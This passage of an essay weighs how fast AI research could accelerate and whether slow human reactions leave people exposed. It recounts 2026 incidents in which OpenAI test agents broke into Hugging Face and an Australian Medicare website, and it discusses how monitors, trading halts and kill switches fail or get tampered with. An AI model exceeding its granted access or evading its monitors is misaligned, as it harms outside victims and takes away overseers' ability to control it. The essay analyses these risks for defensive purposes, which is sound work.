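SlowCorp has to use a year's worth of NormalCorp's computing in one week, with fewer and weaker staff. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that it would make at most about a tenth of NormalCorp's progress. AutomatedCorp improves on NormalCorp at least as much as NormalCorp improves on SlowCorp, so he expects it to make at least ten times NormalCorp's progress, and his best guess is about 20 times. AutomatedCorp represents AI researchers who do 50 years of work in one calendar year, so his best guess amounts to a 20-fold speedup in algorithmic progress.

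The factor of 50 is not purely thinking speed. AI systems can work around the clock, which Greenblatt counts as a factor of three:

50 ÷ 3 ≈ 17

He also includes gains from better coordination and from sharing work with weaker models, so the AI researchers could match AutomatedCorp while thinking somewhat less than 17 times as fast as a person.

The argument depends on losses and gains being roughly symmetrical, and Greenblatt and Lifland admit several ways in which they might not be:

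- **Short periods:** People need time to get started on a project, so a week may be worth much less than a fiftieth of a year. Greenblatt suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks to compensate.
- **Team size:** Adding staff helps less as a company grows. The comparison allows for this by cutting the staff only 5-fold but raising it 50-fold, which have similar effects if the exponent falls from 0.7 to 0.3 (5^0.7 ≈ 3.1 and 50^0.3 ≈ 3.2).
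- **Top researchers:** SlowCorp loses its best people, while AutomatedCorp gains more people of a quality NormalCorp already has. If a few exceptional researchers matter most, the loss is larger than the gain.
- **Balance:** NormalCorp may already divide its money well between staff and chips. A wheat farm with a hundredth of its usual water loses most of its crop, but one with a hundred times as much water gains little.
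- **Limits:** Researchers may already be close to making the best possible use of their computing.

Greenblatt answers the last two with a story about aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have equally powerful computers. If the aliens asked what thinking 50 times faster would do for them, they would in effect be asking what something like today's human companies can do. People have no particular reason to assume that the benefits of faster thinking stop at human speed.

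This is a good reason not to treat human speed as a natural limit, but it doesn't make the comparison symmetrical. SlowCorp needs about 500 million H100s, or 625,000 per employee, to use its computing in a week. AI researchers have developed their methods for a very different balance of people and chips. A company that had always had so little labour would have automated far more of its testing, and would probably do much better than a present company put in the same position. The thought experiment may therefore exaggerate the harm from slow thinking, and so the benefit of fast thinking.

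The comparison also leaves out much of the time AI researchers would spend waiting for experiments. AutomatedCorp's 50 years would be long enough for a five-year training run, but Greenblatt asks readers to ignore this advantage because real AI researchers would have only one calendar year. At 50 times human speed, a week-long experiment would feel to them like almost a year.

### More labour with the same computing

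AI research requires computing for experiments as well as thought. If the number and speed of researchers rise while the stock of chips stays the same, the researchers may soon have more ideas than they can test. Economists often represent this with a general version of the formula that Demirer and colleagues used for code:

Y = (w × L^ρ + (1 − w) × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*Y* is the rate of progress, *L* is labour and *C* is computing power, all of which start at 1. The weight *w* sets the initial importance of labour. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, describes how easily labour can replace computing power. If *σ* is zero, adding researchers does not speed up progress unless computing power also increases.

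Suppose labour and computing have equal weights and the elasticity is 0.5, which makes *ρ* equal to −1. With computing fixed, the formula becomes:

Y = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5)

With 900 times as much labour, progress is 1.998 times as fast. Even unlimited labour can only double it, as in Amdahl's law when half of a job is waiting. Other elasticities give very different answers, still with equal weights:

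| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 900 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.87 (ρ = −0.155) | 2.9 | 13 | about 88 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 30 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 240 | no limit |

Forethought assumes an elasticity of 1 and calls this an important assumption. Greenblatt has suggested a formula with the same elasticity and exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing. The AI Futures Model uses about 0.87 between coding labour and computing for experiments. In the table, using 0.87 instead of 1 more than halves the effect of having 900 times the labour.

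A low elasticity would not by itself prove that automation achieves little, because the result also depends on the weights. AI 2027's forecasters asked AI researchers how much they would slow down with a tenth of the computing, and the answer was about 40%. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula predicts a slowdown of 82%. To match the researchers' answer at the same elasticity, computing needs a weight of only about 0.074, and the limit with unlimited labour becomes:

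1 ÷ 0.074 ≈ 13.5

So someone could accept the low elasticity and still expect progress to become more than ten times as fast. But the 40% answer is a guess about an unfamiliar situation. When the forecasters asked researchers about having many AI helpers but no extra computing power, the researchers mostly expected to work only somewhat faster, according to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*.

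Greenblatt also points out that the computing available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. He therefore doubts that research works well only within a narrow range of labour and computing. But the field had over a decade to adapt, and its workforce grew too. Automated researchers could multiply labour within months while computing stayed fixed, and no historical data cover that case. Greenblatt thinks people could be confident about the returns only after experiments that deliberately varied the amount of labour.

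Better researchers might also need less computing for each discovery. They could test ideas on smaller models, stop failing experiments earlier and make fewer mistakes that waste a run. Greenblatt supposes that by AutomatedCorp's time a company could train a model roughly comparable to GPT-4 in a week on 100 H100s. Kokotajlo and Lifland accounted for such gains but still guessed that a superhuman coder would speed up algorithmic progress only about 5 times, despite writing code about 100 times faster. People would still have to choose the experiments and wait for the results. They guessed a 25-times speedup for a superhuman AI researcher, which can choose experiments as well as the best people.

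### More researchers at once

Doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles the rate of progress, a shortfall known as the parallelization penalty. Models commonly represent it by raising the number of researchers to a power below 1. With Forethought's exponent of 0.6, a thousand researchers are worth about 63 working at the same speed without the penalty. The penalty applies to numbers but not to speed, so the same total amount of thinking can be worth very different amounts:

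| Copies | Speed compared with a person | Effective researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | 900^0.6 ≈ 59 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 × 30^0.6 ≈ 231 |
| 1 | 900 | 900 |

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this model of the penalty is still too generous. Under it, each additional researcher contributes less than the last but still contributes something, so enough researchers can produce any rate of progress. With an exponent of 0.6, for example, about 74 million times as many researchers could make a year's progress in ten minutes. Trammell considers this implausible because no number of engineers joining a robot factory could double its productivity in ten minutes, since they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements.

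He therefore adds a second quantity, which he calls parallelization technology. It includes anything that lets people or machines divide research, carry out the parts simultaneously and combine the results. An accurate simulator of a factory line would be one example, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents is another. The useful amount of research is limited by whichever is scarcer:

effective research = min(research inputs, parallelization technology)

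What happens after AI automates research then depends on how quickly this technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the effective research inputs, the usual models still apply, and progress explodes if they predict that it will.
- If it improves more slowly than the inputs but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

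Trammell does not know which of these is most likely. He thinks automation will probably still cause an explosion, and that his model mainly weakens attempts to predict its timing from past growth. He expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, which could produce a large but limited one-time improvement. But identical copies may think too much alike. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

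His article focuses on the number of researchers, but faster thinking would make coordination less of a limit, because a smaller team could do the same amount of thinking.

Fast thought does not shorten the experiments themselves. Each step of a training run depends on the one before, as in other inherently serial problems. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but Trammell expects only technological advances, such as faster-running chips, to shorten a single sequence of them. Suppose a project needs 20 experiments in a row, each lasting a day and followed by a day of thought about what to try next:

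| | Time for experiments | Time for thought | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researcher | 20 days | 20 days | 40 days |
| Researcher 30 times as fast | 20 days | 16 hours | 20.7 days |
| Researcher 30 times as fast, using one-hour experiments | 20 hours | 16 hours | 1.5 days |

Thinking 30 times faster saves less than half of the project's time unless the experiments also become shorter. If the researcher can answer the same questions with hour-long tests on small models, the project finishes almost 27 times faster. But some methods may work on small models and fail on large ones, and in those cases the researcher still has to wait for the longer run.

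Trammell suggests measuring the limit directly by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and a fixed amount of time. The results would show the group size at which additional agents begin to repeat each other's work. Varying the agents' speed as well would test how far faster thinking can substitute for more agents.

### Acceleration so far

Anthropic says that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a member of METR's staff writing in a personal capacity, uses this figure to estimate how much more each researcher achieves. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up none of their other work:

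8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The result barely depends on how easily code can replace other research work. If it replaces other work poorly, researchers would move most of their time elsewhere, so coding must have become very fast to produce eight times as much code. If it replaces other work well, they would spend more time coding, so a smaller speedup could explain the increase:

| Elasticity between code and other work | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Gain per researcher |
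|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

Under Kwa's assumptions, an elasticity of zero cannot fit the data, because code output could then at most double. Demirer and colleagues' much lower estimate of 0.25, from GitHub projects, would require coding to be more than 250 times faster. The two studies measure different kinds of work, but the conflict may also mean that much of Anthropic's additional code is not very useful.

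Kwa's best guess is a gain of about 2.5 times, because AI probably helps most with the least important code. AI may also write longer code for the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. Correcting for a value near the middle of that range reduces Kwa's estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1. The developers in that trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. This is a good reason to discount a March 2026 survey in which Anthropic's staff typically reported a fourfold gain in output. Other people at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

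Even if each researcher achieves 2.5 times as much, the company's research does not progress 2.5 times as fast, because it still needs computing. With Greenblatt's exponent for labour:

2.5^0.55 ≈ 1.7

Doubling the overall pace would take a gain of about 3.5 times per researcher, which Kwa thinks would require AI to do more than 90% of the coding. His estimate is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the company's pace. The company said the gains came mostly from engineering and much less from judgement about what to research. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic again found no sustained doubling due to AI. The same month, Cunningham and others concluded that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves.

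These findings suggest that models able to write many times faster than people have so far sped up research by a much smaller factor. They do not test Forethought's scenario or AutomatedCorp, in which AI has already taken over all the research. AI 2027's forecasts probably overestimated the speedup before that point, partly because of a programming error. Lifland and Jurkovic's model was supposed to increase the speedup gradually as AI approached the superhuman coder, but in one example it used a speedup of 3.1 times at the halfway point instead of the intended 1.9. The error moved their median date for the superhuman coder by about nine months.

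Research could accelerate even if AI gets no faster. Kwa estimates that the computing available for AI is tripling every year. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 for computing, this growth multiplies effective research input by about 1.6 (3^0.45) each year, nearly as much as the full effect he attributes to AI coding so far. He guesses that AI could double Anthropic's overall pace within about a year of his July 2026 note.

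## Whether slow human reactions put people at risk

A machine can do damage without transforming science, if it finishes something harmful before anyone stops it. People can stop an action that is under way only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time the machine needs to finish

In laboratory tests people react within a few tenths of a second, but they are waiting for a signal and already know how to respond to it. In an unexpected emergency, working out what is happening can take minutes or months. The worry is that machines will cut the time available to respond to seconds, while people will still need as long as they do now.

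### People in slow motion

In his years of warning people about the risks of AI, Andrew Critch noticed that they would respond to any single story of disaster by thinking of a way to prevent it, and then stop worrying. In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, Critch (2022) recommends first showing them a slow-motion video filmed from a train coming to a stop, in which the people it passes barely seem to move. He asks the viewer to imagine AI systems all over the world deciding and acting 10 million times faster than people for a year, while people stand around like plants or rocks. At that ratio, one second for a person is about 116 days for the machines.

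The video shows a much smaller difference than the factor of 10 million, which compares transistors with neurons. A commenter worked out that the camera took 1,300 frames a second and the video plays 50, so it is slowed down 26 times. Measured in words, GPT-5.6 Sol's fastest service is already more than 26 times as fast as a person, but no AI system comes near 10 million.

The comparison also assumes that the machines have the skills to run a civilisation without people. Like Vinge's sped-up dog, a plant living 10 million times faster would gain no new abilities. Critch agrees that speed is neither necessary nor sufficient for danger, but considers it important in many scenarios. He tried the argument on about 30 people, and the half or so who also saw the video seemed to spend longer thinking of dangers for themselves. This suggests that the video is persuasive, but it isn't evidence that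 the comparison is accurate.

Several commenters object that the machines would still have to wait for people and for physical processes. Moving faster also takes more energy, which grows with the square of the speed, so a drone flying 100 times faster would need at least 10,000 times the energy. One commenter replies with the example of a war, or a contest between two companies, in which one side gets only four days a year. Good secrecy, the commenter argues, would hardly make up for a handicap of about 90 times. The same commenter worries about machines having to wait for people, because anyone who lets them decide without asking would gain an advantage over those who don't.

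### The flash crash of May 2010

The best-documented failure at machine speed happened on the American stock market on 6 May 2010. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, quote the official timeline at length. It starts with the E-Mini, a contract whose value follows an index of 500 large American companies:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A fund's program starts selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
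| 2:32–2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 of them, and the E-Mini falls 5.1% |
| 2:45:28 | Orders to buy fall below 1% of their level that morning, and the exchange's software pauses E-Mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| 2:40–3:00 | Traders in over 300 other securities make more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | Most prices are back near their earlier levels |

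The fund had set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule worked badly in a panic. When other programs pass the same contracts back and forth, volume rises even though nobody wants to keep the contracts, and a program that follows volume sells faster. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times its earlier level. The program kept selling until 2:51, when the market was already recovering, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

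Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within milliseconds, made the crash worse but did not cause it. These firms' programs bought or sold the last contracts available at a price just before the price moved, which left slower traders with the losses. None of the programs could reason about anything beyond trading, so the crash supports the earlier point that a system needs speed more than intelligence to do harm.

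The 2010 flash crash is weaker evidence that people react too slowly. Thirteen minutes is enough time to notice a falling price and switch off a program. Understanding the fall was much harder, because a trader watching it could not tell whether a program had gone wrong or the rest of the market had heard bad news. The regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), took almost five months to publish their explanation.

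### Making machines wait

The five-second pause at 2:45:28 followed a rule people had written beforehand. Mother Jones (2010) quotes the official finding that pressure to sell eased during the pause and interest in buying grew. Nobody could have diagnosed the problem in five seconds, so if the pause helped, it did so by interrupting programs that were reacting to one another and letting buyers place new orders.

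Longer halts also give people time to think. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, asked for "deep breath mechanisms" in his *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that after the crash, regulators required exchanges to stop trading in a stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short pauses that end with an auction. The exchange collects orders during the pause and matches them all at once, so a trader gains nothing by being a millisecond ahead.

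The crash gives limited evidence of how well halts work. Prices steadied right after the pause, but this was one event and they might have steadied anyway. The pause also covered only the E-Mini. Trading continued in other securities, with some trades at a penny and others at $100,000, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The later 10% rule would have caught those extreme prices, but not a fall like the E-Mini's, which was 5.1% over 13 minutes. A lower threshold would catch more crashes but interrupt more ordinary trading. It might also encourage traders who saw a halt coming to sell before it started.

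Trading halts are practical because every order for a contract goes through an exchange, which can stop them all at once. No single organisation could pause every AI agent on the internet in this way.

### Two breaches in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates:

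| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts staff to unusual activity. They link it to a test and decide not to stop the run |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have compromised an internal system, and take it offline |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
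| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises a new alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its agents, informs Hugging Face and starts containing them |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

METR found in an independent review that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

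An earlier breach took much longer to come to light. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into an Australian government website and retrieved non-public statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

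Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching through billions of past runs. The company then sent its warning to an address meant for tip-offs from the public:

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | up to 55 days |
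| From that record to the email | at least 29 days |
| From the email to the first time staff looked at it | about 36 hours |
| From then until the agency took the website offline | about 4 days |

### Reaction time or late detection

The Medicare case took almost 90 days from the breach to the shutdown. An extra hour of thinking would have added less than 0.05% to that time. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first.

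OpenAI staff noticed a problem two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but they misjudged it and decided that the run could continue, so faster reactions would not have helped them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed warning signs, and the company accepts that some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

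The security company Manifold counted 59 public incidents in which AI agents caused harm their operators did not intend, and found a median of 70 days between the agent's first action and the disclosure, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* The median overstates how long companies take to notice an incident, because some know about it for weeks before they announce it. But the count also leaves out incidents that nobody has discovered.

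Earlier detection can greatly shorten the delay. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unauthorised contact with the internet. This let the company warn New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The Medicare warning took 84 days, and the difference was not due to any change in how fast people could think between June and October.

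Human slowness does matter in another way, because people cannot read everything that fast machines produce. OpenAI has been searching about 50 petabytes of records for signs of misbehaviour. If these were all plain text at six bytes per word, someone reading 540 words a minute would need:

50,000,000,000,000,000 ÷ 6 ÷ 540 ≈ 15 trillion minutes, or about 29 million years

Even when an attack is detected quickly, people may react too slowly to stop it. In an incident that Microsoft described in November, an AI agent took five minutes to go from looking for a way in to extracting secret data. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* points out that a security team could meet a five-minute target for responding to the alarm and still find the data already taken. The essay acknowledges that this is one case and not a typical time. It also cites Britain's National Cyber Security Centre,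 which reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, many of them exploiting familiar weaknesses faster and more cheaply.

The OpenAI agents were trying to pass tests or answer a question, and they did limited damage during the weeks when nobody was watching. A system trying to cause harm could do far more damage in that time.

### Defence at machine speed

If people are too slow to watch fast machines, they can have other machines do it. OpenAI's models are helping to search the 50 petabytes, using about 7,000 dedicated GPUs at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The company also tested the automatic reviewer from its public products on runs from the Hugging Face incident, and reports that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is encouraging, but an attack is easier to find in records already known to contain one.

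Security companies are building similar defences. Khaleej Times' *As AI agent use grows in the UAE* (2026) reports that HelpAG uses more than 20 AI agents in its security centre, with other agents supervising them and a person accountable for the result. It also quotes an executive at Proofpoint, another security company, who says that people "can't react when something's working at machine speed". Both companies sell protection against such attacks, so they have an interest in this view, but the five-minute incident suggests that it is sometimes true.

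Fast automated monitors can still leave people with too much to do. Suppose a monitor checks a billion runs and wrongly flags one in a thousand. Checking the million false alarms at ten minutes each would take one person more than 80 years of full-time work. The operator can let the monitor stop suspicious runs without asking anyone. This works well for a training run, where a mistaken stop wastes some computing, but badly for a hospital's computers, where a mistaken stop might injure a patient.

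People also have to judge whether the monitor's reports are accurate. It may have misinterpreted what it saw, or it may have the same faults as the system it is watching. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by an executive at a security company, advises organisations to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim, not as evidence. It recommends recording the agent's activity on the system that receives its requests, and keeping those records where the agent cannot alter them.

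People can check a monitor without following its reasoning. They can slip 100 known attacks into the records and count how many it reports. If it reports 95, that is some evidence of how well it detects attacks of that kind, provided it can't tell which ones were planted. They can also use two monitors. If each misses 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 1% will get past both. But two copies of one model probably miss the same kinds of attack, so nearly 10% could get past both. People can therefore place some trust in reports from faster machines, but less when the attacks are of a new kind, because nobody has planted those as a test.

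### Who controls the switch

Another reply is that speed doesn't matter much while people control the electricity, the hardware and each system's permissions. A model that thinks a million times faster than its operator still stops when the operator turns off its chips. The Hugging Face incident partly supports this. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it shut down the tests and then the model, and its report mentions no obstacle to doing so.

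But OpenAI also had control of the hardware on 27 June, and its staff saw no need to use it. Control over permissions was less secure, because the agents obtained access that nobody had meant to give them. Different people also control different systems. The Australian agency could take its own website offline but could not stop an agent running on OpenAI's computers. Turning a system off is even harder when many people depend on it, because whoever decides has to weigh a definite loss against a danger that may not be real.

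Human control works better when people set the rules in advance. Eurasia Review argues that the system holding the data should refuse any request outside an agent's assignment, even if investigators have not yet identified a threat. People can spend months deciding which requests to allow, and the system can then refuse the rest in milliseconds. This approach fails if the rules have a gap, and fast agents are good at looking for gaps.

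### Fast failure

A fast system that makes many mistakes may just fail sooner. In an attack on East Asian universities that Amazon reported in November, some long attempts failed. Errors could also expose an unreliable agent long before it achieved anything.

How far this protects people depends on whether anyone notices the failures. If each attempt at a break-in has a 1% chance of success and nothing stops the attacker, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. At one attempt a minute, that takes five hours. Now suppose each failed attempt has some chance of triggering an alarm that stops the attacker for good:

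| Chance that a failure triggers the alarm | Chance that the attacker ever succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | nearly 100% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 50% | 2% |

Speed makes no difference to the last two figures, because a faster attacker both succeeds and sets off the alarm sooner. Speed does matter if the alarm only calls a person, because a fast attacker can make many more attempts before that person arrives. Some failures also cause harm. For example, the program that started the flash crash was a poor way to sell 75,000 contracts, and it disrupted the whole market.

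### When slowness is harmless

Slow reactions do little harm when at least one of these conditions holds:

- **The action takes longer than the response.** A hostile project that has to build a factory gives people months to notice it, as long as somebody is looking.
- **An automatic rule stops the action first.** The rule must recognise the danger without understanding it fully, and the fast system must be unable to change the rule.
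- **People can undo the damage.** Most prices had recovered within 36 minutes of the start of the flash crash, although some traders lost money. Nobody can make stolen data secret again.

Slow human reactions are most clearly dangerous when an action is quick and irreversible and nobody has written a rule for it, such as a new kind of attack on a power network. Systems that react to one another can also be dangerous, because each may follow sensible limits while together they produce something nobody planned for. If a system can tamper with its own monitors, people may wrongly believe that an alarm will warn them.

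Preparation can create these conditions, but most of it is still voluntary. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that three US agencies published ten practices in October 2026 for preparing for, detecting and recovering from incidents with rogue AI agents. A TechRadar writer objects that the practices mainly address organisations that train or test such agents, while the victims so far have been outsiders.

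Competition also discourages preparation. A company whose agents ask permission before every risky step will finish later than a rival whose agents don't, so each company has a reason to remove these waits, even though they protect everyone else. A trading halt avoids this problem because it stops all traders at once, so none of them is worse off for waiting.
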